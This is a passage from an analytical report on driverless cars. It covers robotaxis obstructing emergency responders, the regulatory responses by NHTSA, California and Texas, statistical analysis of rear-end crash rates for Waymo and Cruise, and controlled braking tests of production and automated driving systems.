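Similar cases have since occurred in other cities, mostly involving Waymo. During a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). City officials called a public safety meeting, which Waymo declined to attend (OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026)). According to Shepardson, local media in Dallas reported in late May that a Waymo car had partly blocked the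 route of fire trucks heading to an apartment fire.

Police officers and firefighters have had to drive Waymo cars out of the way in at least six emergencies, including the Austin shooting and a California wildfire. That figure comes from a TechCrunch investigation, as summarized in The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026). The summary is AI-written, so it may misreport the figure.

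A broader CNN investigation in 2026 found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised the findings, which included allegations that Waymo cars had interfered with responders, entered construction zones, failed to give way to pedestrians and driven into flooded streets. San Francisco officials told CNN that stalled robotaxis often took up police officers' time. Waymo's staff also asked responders to check on passengers who had not got out, some of whom turned out to be drunk and asleep. A San Francisco fire crew had reported the same thing in April 2023.

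Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. It also said it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

### Why these counts give no rate

CNN's collection is not enough to confirm or refute Waymo's reply, because whether hundreds of incidents is many or few depends on how far the cars drove. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, but there is no complete public count of interference with responders to compare with that mileage.

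The number of incidents can rise while the rate per mile falls. According to company figures cited by the IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, Waymo's cars drove about 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, more than 190 times as many. If the number of incidents had grown 100-fold over those two years, the rate per mile would still have fallen by almost half.

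The records also lack a baseline for how often human drivers obstruct responders. The fire engine that met a Cruise car in April 2022 was also stuck behind a rubbish truck whose driver had got out. In March 2023, a fire officer who found two Cruise cars in the way on Geary Street also complained in his report about double-parked cars opposite them. The department had a special form for robotaxis, whereas a crew that squeezed past a badly parked car would probably not have reported it. The logs therefore can't be used to determine whether robotaxis obstruct responders more often than human drivers do. They are much better evidence that some methods used with human drivers, such as shouting at them to back up, did not work on robotaxis.

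### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, sent an open letter to developers of driverless vehicles. In it, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders over the previous several months. The agency had documented vehicles driving straight into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA did not name any companies or incidents in the letter, and gave no numbers.

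The letter called the inability to handle such situations a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, this usually means that a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. A car that traps an ambulance by stopping for a siren as programmed would fit the description. The term places responsibility on the developer without using the word "defect", which would point towards a recall.

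NHTSA also refused to treat emergency scenes as rare "edge cases". The NTSB had taken a similar view of the pedestrians Uber's fleet repeatedly encountered outside crosswalks. Individual emergencies are unpredictable, but a company with hundreds of cars in a city knows that some of them will meet a fire engine on a narrow street.

The agency planned to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. On 30 July it announced that it was updating its 2017 guidance for automated vehicles, and opened a public docket on subjects including responder interactions and remote assistance. As part of the same announcement, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's review published the next day, noted that the July letter was not binding and set no performance standard. The review does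 not report what the developers proposed at the meetings.

### Cars that drive into the scene

Blocking an ambulance and driving into a fire scene are different design problems, although the letter treats them as parts of one pattern. A car that blocks an ambulance may need to move more readily, but the same change could make it more likely to drive over a hose.

A driverless car that stops at an emergency scene may still make a bad decision afterwards. In June 2022, one in San Francisco stopped in front of hoses full of water, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph and drove over them. Firefighters at another scene smashed a Cruise car's front window to stop it from driving over hoses. Mission Local reported that in 2023 a Waymo car near a fire hose did not stop even after a police officer lit a road flare in front of it. Zoox's smoke recall in 2026 also followed a case in which a robotaxi drove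 into a fire scene.

An automated car can also fail after it has recognised an emergency vehicle. In August 2023 a Cruise car entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on. Cruise said that its software had identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view (Fox Business' *Cruise robotaxi crashes into firetruck in San Francisco*). If so, the car probably failed to predict correctly what the truck would do, or to respond properly to that prediction.

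Recent incidents on California's freeways involved too little caution. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another was filmed trying to get round police cars that were running a traffic break (Woodard, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, 2026). In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, often so that people can work on the road ahead.

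The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The agency called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five US areas where it had driven on them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It had already suspended freeway trips in May, after a rider reported that a car had driven through a work zone.

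In June 2023 a Waymo car stopped on a freeway for a fire engine whose crew only wanted to get past. In November 2026 another Waymo car on a freeway tried to pass police cars when the officers wanted it to stay back. The software had no doubt changed a great deal between the two incidents, but they show why making the cars more or less cautious in general would not solve the problem. The right response depended on what the responders were trying to do.

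### What California and Texas now require

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that give responders a way to contact companies and move their cars. According to Fischer, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, proposed a bill in July with similar federal requirements.

| | California's rules | Mullin's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from responders | The company must respond within 30 seconds | A hotline open at all hours, with a 30-second response standard |
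| Orders to leave or avoid an area | Cars must comply within two minutes | The same time limit, for orders lasting up to 72 hours |
| Handling of the vehicle | Responders must have access to a manual override | NHTSA must set minimum standards for supporting responders within two years |
| Penalties | The DMV can restrict or suspend permits | Civil penalties |

The California DMV also requires companies to make yearly updates to their plans for dealing with responders. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies must send the DMV details of incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases (KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*).

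Phil Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company (*Driverless cars can now get citations*). He thought the consequences of accumulated notices matter more. The DMV's strongest threat is its control over permits. The department can limit a fleet's size and restrict where, how fast and in what weather it operates (CDLLife).

The time limits are still long for an emergency, though they are short compared with the delays in San Francisco's logs, many of which lasted five to ten minutes. The city's fire department warns that a fire can double in size in a minute, so it could quadruple in the two minutes California allows for clearing an area. The Austin ambulance waited about that long. An order to clear an area also does little to help when a single robotaxi blocks a fire engine on its way to a call, before anyone has had reason to close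 the street.

A quick answer helps only if the person who answers can move the car. Waymo's operator responded to the ladder truck's crew in April 2023, but the car still blocked the street. The manual override may therefore be the more valuable requirement, although it takes a firefighter away from other work.

Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in June 2026 after the vehicles blocked emergency responders. Companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and will face closer oversight (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). Licensing could give Texas leverage like that California has through its permits.

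It is too early to tell whether these rules have reduced interference. San Francisco's detailed fire reports stop in August 2023, almost three years before the rules, and fleets and software have changed too much since then for a fair comparison. The freeway restriction shows that the DMV is willing to act, but it came after the cars had entered the construction zone. California should eventually be able to measure interference better, because companies now have to report the miles they drive. If the state also published how long each car took to clear the way, outsiders could check whether delays were becoming shorter and less frequent per mile.

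## Crash statistics: are automated vehicles struck from behind more often?

Police record the crashes of human drivers, so researchers can compare them with those of automated vehicles. Researchers cannot make this comparison for stalls or blocked emergency vehicles, because nobody counts how often human drivers cause them.

Rear-end collisions make up a large share of automated vehicles' crashes, and the automated vehicle is nearly always the one in front. This could mean that automated vehicles brake too abruptly, or that they have few crashes of other kinds. To tell which, one needs to compare their rate of rear-end collisions per mile with that of human drivers.

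### Share and rate

Suppose human drivers and a fleet of robotaxis each drive 10 million miles in the same city, with these invented results:

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 10 | 7 |
| All other crashes | 30 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 14 |
| Share hit from behind | 25% | 50% |

Other drivers hit the robotaxis from behind 30 per cent less often, but these collisions make up twice as large a share of the robotaxis' crashes. The share rises because the other crashes fall by more than three quarters. A fleet that never ran a red light or left the road would have a high share of rear-end collisions even if it braked smoothly.

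A low share of rear-end collisions can also be misleading. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered crashes serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. Rear-end collisions made up 30 per cent of Waymo's driverless crashes (19 of 64) but only 17 per cent of Cruise's (7 of 41). Yet it was Cruise that recalled its fleet over unexpected hard braking. Its share was lower partly because it had proportionally more crashes of other kinds, such as side-on collisions.

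### What the vehicles were doing when they were hit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, sorted California crash reports from April 2018 to January 2024 by how the vehicles were moving just before the crash. They kept 322 crashes in which the vehicle was driving itself and there was one other party. Five of their categories are rear-end collisions:

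| Movement before the crash | Crashes | Share of the 322 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in front stopped | 105 | 32.6% |
| Vehicle behind manoeuvring, for example changing lanes | 38 | 11.8% |
| Vehicle in front decelerating | 35 | 10.9% |
| Vehicle in front moving at a lower constant speed | 7 | 2.2% |
| Vehicle in front accelerating | 6 | 1.9% |

Together these make up 59 per cent of the crashes. The categories do not show which vehicle was automated, but the automated vehicles were damaged mostly at the rear, so they were usually in front.

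Abrupt braking is most likely to have played a part in the 35 crashes in which the vehicle in front was decelerating, although many of those vehicles may have been slowing normally. It may also have contributed when the vehicle behind was manoeuvring, but a driver who misjudges an overtake can hit a car travelling at a steady speed.

Many of the stopped vehicles had an ordinary reason to be stationary. Li and colleagues looked for combinations of circumstances associated with each type of rear-end collision, and the most common one for stopped vehicles was an automated vehicle waiting at a signal on the approach to a junction. Others involved vehicles waiting at stop signs, giving way before a turn or waiting to merge from a ramp. If another car hits a robotaxi that has been standing at a red light for ten seconds, the collision provides no evidence about how the robotaxi brakes.

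However, "stopped" describes only the moment before impact. In the earlier example of two cars 15 metres apart, the first car braked at 7 metres per second squared and had just stopped when the second hit it. Li and colleagues would have classified the first car as stopped, even if it had no need to stop. The true number of crashes involving abrupt braking could therefore be higher or lower than 35.

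Federal data show a similar pattern. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, presented an analysis by NHTSA staff of 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles reported under the SGO up to June 2025. About 31 per cent were rear-end collisions, and in 97 per cent of those the other vehicle hit the automated one. When the ADS was driving, the automated vehicle was doing the following before it was hit:

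| | No safety driver | Safety driver on board |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 78% | 68% |
| Moving at a lower constant speed | 13% | 15% |
| Decelerating | 9% | 17% |

About 50 vehicles were decelerating, split almost evenly between driverless and test vehicles. The difference in percentages might mean that driverless vehicles brake more smoothly, but it could also reflect newer software or more time spent waiting in city traffic.

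Rear-end collisions made up 57 per cent of crashes with a safety driver on board and the ADS engaged, but about 25 per cent of driverless crashes. The driverless share is lower partly because companies reported many other minor contacts involving driverless vehicles, including 163 in which another vehicle reversed into one. Older figures from test vehicles can therefore greatly overstate the share of rear-end collisions among crashes involving today's robotaxis.

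### Hitting and being hit

When one human driver rear-ends another, one vehicle hits and the other is hit, so the two roles are equally common. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared this even split with driverless vehicles' rear-end collisions from 2021 to 2024 that involved an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag. For every 100 in which another vehicle hit the driverless one, there were about 12 in which the driverless one hit the vehicle in front (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 23).

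This ratio can be calculated without mileage data, so Jang could include companies that do not publish theirs. But it would be low either if driverless vehicles rarely hit others or if others hit them unusually often, which abrupt braking could cause. Only crash rates per mile can distinguish these explanations, and Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate those rates.

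### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. Its own crash data comes from SGO reports, and the human benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates.

The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts usually have more crashes per mile. It also raises the injury crash figures for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does not adjust the figures for crashes in which an airbag deployed.

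Waymo marks both differences in rear-end collisions as statistically significant. The author approximated the intervals from Waymo's counts, without accounting for uncertainty in the benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 169 | 88 | −48% (−58% to −36%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 57 | 34 | −41% (−59% to −17%) |

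Waymo's vehicles are in rear-end injury collisions at roughly half the rate of human drivers. The reduction is much larger for its other injury crashes, at 96 per cent for collisions between vehicles at intersections, for example. Rear-end collisions therefore make up about 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17 per cent for human drivers.

These figures combine crashes in which a Waymo car hit another vehicle with crashes in which it was hit. A car that almost never runs into the vehicle ahead could nearly halve its total while being hit from behind just as often.

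A rough calculation suggests that this is close to what happened. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's injury crashes, other vehicles hit the Waymo car in about 79 of the 88. Human drivers would be expected to be hit in about half of 169 crashes, or 85. The reduction is only about 7 per cent, and with so few crashes the true difference could plausibly be from a quarter fewer to a sixth more. The same calculation for airbag crashes gives about 30 for Waymo and 28 for human drivers, which is no real difference.

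The injury estimate also depends heavily on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the expected number would fall from 85 to about 57, and Waymo's cars would appear to be hit from behind over a third more often than human drivers. Some correction is needed, because Waymo must report injuries that a human driver might not. But the 32 per cent figure is a national estimate for all injury crashes, and drivers may be more or less likely to report a sore neck after a rear-end collision than an injury from another kind of crash.

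*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed comparison by crash type and covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It used local benchmarks of the same kind and divided crashes into eleven groups. According to ScienceBlog, Waymo's cars were significantly less likely to hit others from behind, but slightly more likely to be hit from behind in Phoenix. The increase may be chance, but it is consistent with Waymo having improved its own driving much more than it has reduced collisions caused by the drivers behind.

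### An independent comparison

Teoh and colleagues reached a more favourable result with a different method. They started with 977 incidents in the SGO data from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve an engaged ADS. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the vehicle's sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they included doubtful cases.

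This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles. The researchers compared them with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, again excluding freeway crashes.

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
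| Was hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

The last two rows cover only collisions between two vehicles, which is why the human rates are identical. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven cars. However, the estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes a ratio of 1, so the difference is not statistically significant.

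In the same data, as in the invented example, being hit from behind accounted for a larger share of Waymo's crashes (20 per cent) than of human drivers' (11 per cent), even though Waymo's rate was lower.

The two comparisons measure different things. Most of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted injured nobody, whereas the calculation from Waymo's figures covers only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Teoh and colleagues also used human drivers' crash rates for whole urban areas, without adjusting for the streets where Waymo drives most.

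Together, the two comparisons suggest that Waymo's cars are hit from behind about as often as human-driven cars, or somewhat less. Neither points to a large increase, although a small one remains possible. Waymo's current mileage is more than five times what the IIHS study covered, so repeating the study now should give a much clearer answer. At the same crash rate, it would include about 70 such collisions, and the interval would narrow to roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

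Neither comparison covers freeways, where a needless stop could be much more dangerous. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides the first human crash benchmarks specifically for freeways, so researchers could extend the comparison once robotaxis have driven enough miles there.

### Earlier studies and insurance claims

The idea that automated vehicles are often hit by other drivers dates to the earliest test fleets. According to Jang's summary, Favarò and colleagues found in 2017 that most crashes in California's first reports were rear-end collisions in which the automated vehicle was hit, usually at or near zero speed. Uber's 25 rear-end collisions before the Tempe crash fit this pattern.

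Waymo's early record was similar. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 16 rear-end collisions, 14 actual and two simulated. In 15 of them, the other vehicle hit Waymo's. Abrupt braking does not explain eight of the actual collisions, in which Waymo's vehicle had been travelling straight and was either stopped at a traffic control (six) or slowing gradually for a traffic control or traffic (two).

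Results from one company do not necessarily apply to another, and averaging them can hide the differences. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise had significantly more.

Comparisons can also be made fairer by matching crashes that happened in similar conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding did this in a 2024 study, which Jang also summarises, with 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated group was less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. These results are weak evidence of how often robotaxis are hit from behind, because the automated group included vehicles with driver assistance and the study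 matched crashes by conditions such as lighting, not by how the vehicles braked.

Waymo also cites two studies by the reinsurer Swiss Re that analysed insurance claims. The first, published in 2024, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was limited to recent car models.

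These are strong results for Waymo's overall safety, but they are poorly suited to studying rear-end collisions because the studies used liability claims, which people make against the party they consider responsible. A driver who hits a robotaxi from behind is usually presumed to be at fault and has little reason to claim against Waymo, so most such collisions would not count against the company. The low number of claims does suggest that drivers seldom succeed in blaming a Waymo car for braking.

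### How reporting affects the numbers

Automated vehicle companies have had to report many minor collisions that human drivers would have settled between themselves or ignored. Teoh and colleagues judged that 209 of the 262 rear-end collisions in their sample were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Counting all 262 would have made rear-end collisions look about five times as common as counting only the other 53.

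Li and colleagues repeat an older comparison of one crash per 42,017 miles for automated vehicles with one per roughly 500,000 miles for conventional ones. But California required companies to report crashes with any amount of damage, while the usual threshold for reporting a human driver's crash to the police is about $1,000. Much of the apparent twelvefold difference may come from the reporting rules.

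A fall in reported rear-end collisions after June 2025 may reflect the looser reporting rules that took effect that month rather than smoother braking. Waymo's counts of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are less affected, because companies still have to report them.

Some data include crashes in which a person was driving. *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment* (Jiao, Baik and colleagues, 2025) examined 496 crash reports from San Francisco between 2019 and 2024. In 43.8 per cent of them, the automated driving was disengaged. Li and colleagues excluded such crashes, but anyone who counted rear-end collisions in the unfiltered reports would attribute some human braking to software.

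Comparisons by crash type can also leave the collisions most relevant to abrupt braking out of the rear-end count. Teoh and colleagues put any crash involving a motorcyclist or cyclist in a separate category, even if the rider hit the vehicle from behind, and Waymo also separates these crashes from collisions between larger vehicles. The four collisions in the Zoox investigation all involved vulnerable road users, so Teoh and colleagues would not have counted any of them as rear-end collisions. Waymo lists only eight motorcycle crashes with injuries, against 43 expected, so adding them would not greatly change its results.

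Waymo also leaves out crashes that involved no contact with its vehicle, because police data do not count such a vehicle as involved. If a robotaxi braked needlessly and the driver behind swerved into a third car, Waymo's comparison would not include the crash.

### Does being hit from behind mean braking too abruptly?

Even a perfectly measured crash rate would not show why the collisions happened. A car driven in a dense city has to stop often, and it may be hit from behind each time. If each stop carried the same risk, a vehicle that stopped twice as often per mile would be hit twice as often, however gently it braked. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes.

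Hesitation could also lead to collisions without hard braking. Li and colleagues found that one common pattern was an automated vehicle giving way while turning right. A driver waiting behind may look left, see a gap in the traffic and pull forward, assuming the car in front has gone. Such a crash may result from overcaution, but smoother braking would not prevent it. A human driver who waits for a safe gap can be hit in the same way.

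Jang considers whether abrupt braking might explain why automated vehicles are so often the ones hit in rear-end collisions. In the more serious of these collisions, the struck vehicle was stationary at impact in 52 per cent of cases when it was automated and 65 per cent when it was human-driven. Jang concludes that the data do not show that abrupt braking raises the rate at which automated vehicles are hit.

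This is not convincing evidence against abrupt braking. If fewer automated vehicles were stationary, more were moving, and some of those could have been braking hard. Some of the stationary vehicles may also have stopped abruptly just before the impact. The percentages are compatible with abrupt braking being either common or rare.

A low overall rate also does not rule out a braking problem worth fixing. According to the IIHS figures, human drivers are hit from behind about 43 times per 100 million miles and Waymo's cars about 26 times. Suppose, as an invented example, that steadier driving alone would reduce Waymo's figure to 20, but needless braking added six. Waymo's cars would still be hit much less often than human drivers, but needless braking would be involved in almost a quarter of their rear-end collisions.

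Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor to 7 of the 53 rear-end collisions that might have been reported to the police. It struck the other vehicle in only three of the 53, so in at least four of the seven it was hit from behind.

The four crashes do not prove needless braking, because the study does not explain what the vehicles did wrong in each case. On the other hand, the study relied on the companies' own descriptions, which may leave out unflattering details, as Zoox's original report on its San Francisco crash did.

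### The data that would settle it

Crash reports would need to include what happened in the seconds before impact. The most useful measurements would be:

- The automated vehicle's speed and deceleration over the last ten seconds or so, to separate a long wait at a light from an emergency stop that had just ended.
- The gap to the vehicle behind and its speed, to show whether its driver could have stopped in time.
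- What the automated vehicle was braking for, and whether a later review found a real hazard.

Robotaxis already record most of this. Reviewers could then identify the collisions in which the vehicle braked hard without good reason and the driver behind had left a normal gap. The number of these collisions per million miles would measure harm from abrupt braking much better than the total number of rear-end collisions.

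Data on how often the vehicles brake hard without being hit would also help. Whether a needless stop leads to a crash depends partly on luck, so crash counts may not reflect how often a fleet makes such stops. Companies would have to report hard braking per mile using the same threshold, and researchers would need the same measurement for human drivers on similar streets. The figures should also include the number of stops per mile. California's new braking reports will provide some of this data, but only for vehicles on testing permits.

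Teoh and colleagues recommend more basic changes to federal reporting, including monthly mileage for each location, standard codes for crash types and a clear record of who or what was driving just before impact. Researchers could then calculate rear-end collision rates for every company, not only Waymo, without reading hundreds of descriptions. They would still need data on deceleration and following distance to determine why the collisions happened.

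NHTSA has some of the necessary data from its Cruise investigation. If the agency published each company's hard-braking events per mile, outsiders could at least check whether Cruise's vehicles braked hard more often than its competitors' did.

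## Controlled tests: braking too much, braking too little, and the driver behind

Crash reports rarely show whether a vehicle had a good reason to brake. In a controlled test, the testers know because they chose whether to put a hazard on the road. They can also repeat the event with one thing changed.

### False-braking tests for production cars

In May 2024 NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a standard for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Most of its tests check that a car brakes when it should. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must at least start to brake at speeds up to about 90 mph.

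The rule also includes two tests for false alarms, as NHTSA confirmed when it amended the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The original proposal called them the steel trench plate and pass-through tests. In the first, the car drives over a metal plate like those road crews use to cover trenches. Metal reflects radar strongly, so the system may mistake the plate for an obstacle. In the second, the car drives between two vehicles parked on either side of its lane. In both tests, the car travels at about 50 mph, and its automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver.

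A car can therefore pass even if it brakes slightly and unnecessarily. This allowance is sensible because if the driver behind took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 6 metres per second squared, the gap between the cars would shrink by just under 5 metres, while a one-second gap at 50 mph is about 22 metres.

The tests cover far fewer situations than real traffic. They include no shadows like those in the complaints about Tesla's phantom braking, no overhead bridges, and no cyclist waiting at the kerb. They are also unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only occasionally. Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason, at random, on average once every 1,000 miles. Ten test runs of 200 metres cover little more than a mile, so the car would have a 99.9 per cent chance of passing.

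Carmakers argue that the standard will cause more false alarms. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reported that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Honda, Volkswagen and others considered the test speeds too high and the requirements too strict. They have a commercial interest in an easier standard, but their complaint has a real technical basis. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 62 mph has to start braking at least 146 feet (about 45 metres) before a stationary vehicle to avoid it, even braking at 1 g. At 25 mph, the speed used in older US tests with a stopped car, the same calculation gives about 9 metres. The system now has to reliably identify an object roughly five times as far away.

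NHTSA denied a petition to reconsider the rule in November 2024 and made only minor changes to it. When the NTSB published its report in March 2026, most new cars were due to comply from 1 September 2029.

### Two crashes in which Ford's system did not brake

Because distant objects are hard to judge, Ford had made its cruise control ignore some of them. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at about 72 mph and pushed it into a second stationary car, killing the drivers of both.

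Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, but they must keep watching the road. The investigators found no record of braking by the drivers or the cars.

BlueCruise controls speed through adaptive cruise control, which Ford designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford told the NTSB it was concerned about the system mistaking signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and about how sudden braking without cause would affect surrounding traffic. Yet drivers could use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention this limitation.

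Above 65 mph, the car therefore relied on its driver and on a separate emergency braking system. That system had no upper speed limit for detecting vehicles, but it needed strong evidence from the camera and radar combined. In Philadelphia, it detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably by radar alone, and did not request braking. The NTSB thought concern about false alarms might explain this, because radar often mistakes fixed objects for hazards. Even full braking for those 0.4 seconds would have reduced the speed by less than 9 mph.

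Ford confirmed the link between filtering out false alarms and failing to brake for the cruise control, but the link is only tentative for the emergency brakes. The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to inattentive drivers, one of whom was also impaired by alcohol, and did not name the filtering as a probable cause of either. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the inability of Ford's systems to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor.

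Ford emphasised that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", ArcaMax reported. This fits the NTSB's account, because a system can work as designed and still miss a hazard that its designers chose to leave to the driver.

In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and do more to limit speeding. Drivers can switch emergency braking off, but neither driver had done so. The board did not ask Ford to make its cruise control brake for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph.

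Earlier braking could have greatly reduced the risk of injury. The NTSB estimated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking 146 feet away. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. FMVSS 127 would require a car to brake in such a case, but above 62 mph it does not specify how much the car must slow down.

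### Testing an automated driving system

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the automated driving system Autoware.Universe on 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. The software is open-source and popular with researchers, but it may not perform as well as commercial systems like Waymo's.

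The tests took place in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The researchers gave the software the exact positions of other road users instead of sensor data, so any failure to brake had to come from a later step than detection, such as prediction or planning.

For most skills, the researchers varied the other road user's speed and distance and calculated how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve. They left out cases that needed almost no response and cases in which no car could have avoided a collision. They ran each of the remaining 783 cases three times. Autoware passed a skill only if it never collided, and it passed 6 of the 14 skills.

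One of the skills it failed was responding to a car turning right in front of it as it drove straight through a junction at 5 metres per second (11 mph). It collided in 6 of 216 runs.

| | 210 runs without a collision | 6 runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the car began to brake | 0.2 to 1.2 s | It never braked |
| Average deceleration | 0.2 to 1.4 m/s² | Almost zero |
| Deceleration needed to stop with a small margin | Up to 5.3 m/s² | 5.6 to 6.1 m/s² |

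The researchers assumed that a car can brake at up to 7.06 metres per second squared on a dry road, so Autoware could have stopped in all six runs. Much gentler braking might have been enough. In one case, three runs began almost identically, with between 1.25 and 1.28 seconds to a collision. Autoware collided in one run without braking, but in the other two it slowed at an average of about 0.7 metres per second squared and just missed the other car.

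Autoware also had many near misses. In 64 of the 210 runs without a collision, the front of the car entered the area where the two paths crossed. The researchers treated the software as a black box, so the test doesn't show why it sometimes failed to brake.

The results for pedestrians are more worrying. At a crosswalk, Autoware took 0.6 to 1.5 seconds to start braking and hit nobody in 150 runs. Away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs, and when it did brake, it took 1.0 to 3.1 seconds to start. Harder cases do not explain the difference, because Autoware hit the pedestrian in 21 of the 27 easiest runs away from a crosswalk but in none of the 78 hardest runs at one.

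This resembles the problem with Uber's software in Tempe, which did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The cause in Autoware may be different, but the test shows that a system can have a pedestrian's exact position and still respond too late.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on the real track, at about 20 mph. In five runs a dummy car turned left across its path, and in the other five a child-sized dummy crossed the road. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten. This is encouraging, but ten runs are too few to show that a system is reliable. A system that failed a quarter of such runs would have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten.

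### Does the assessment penalise needless braking?

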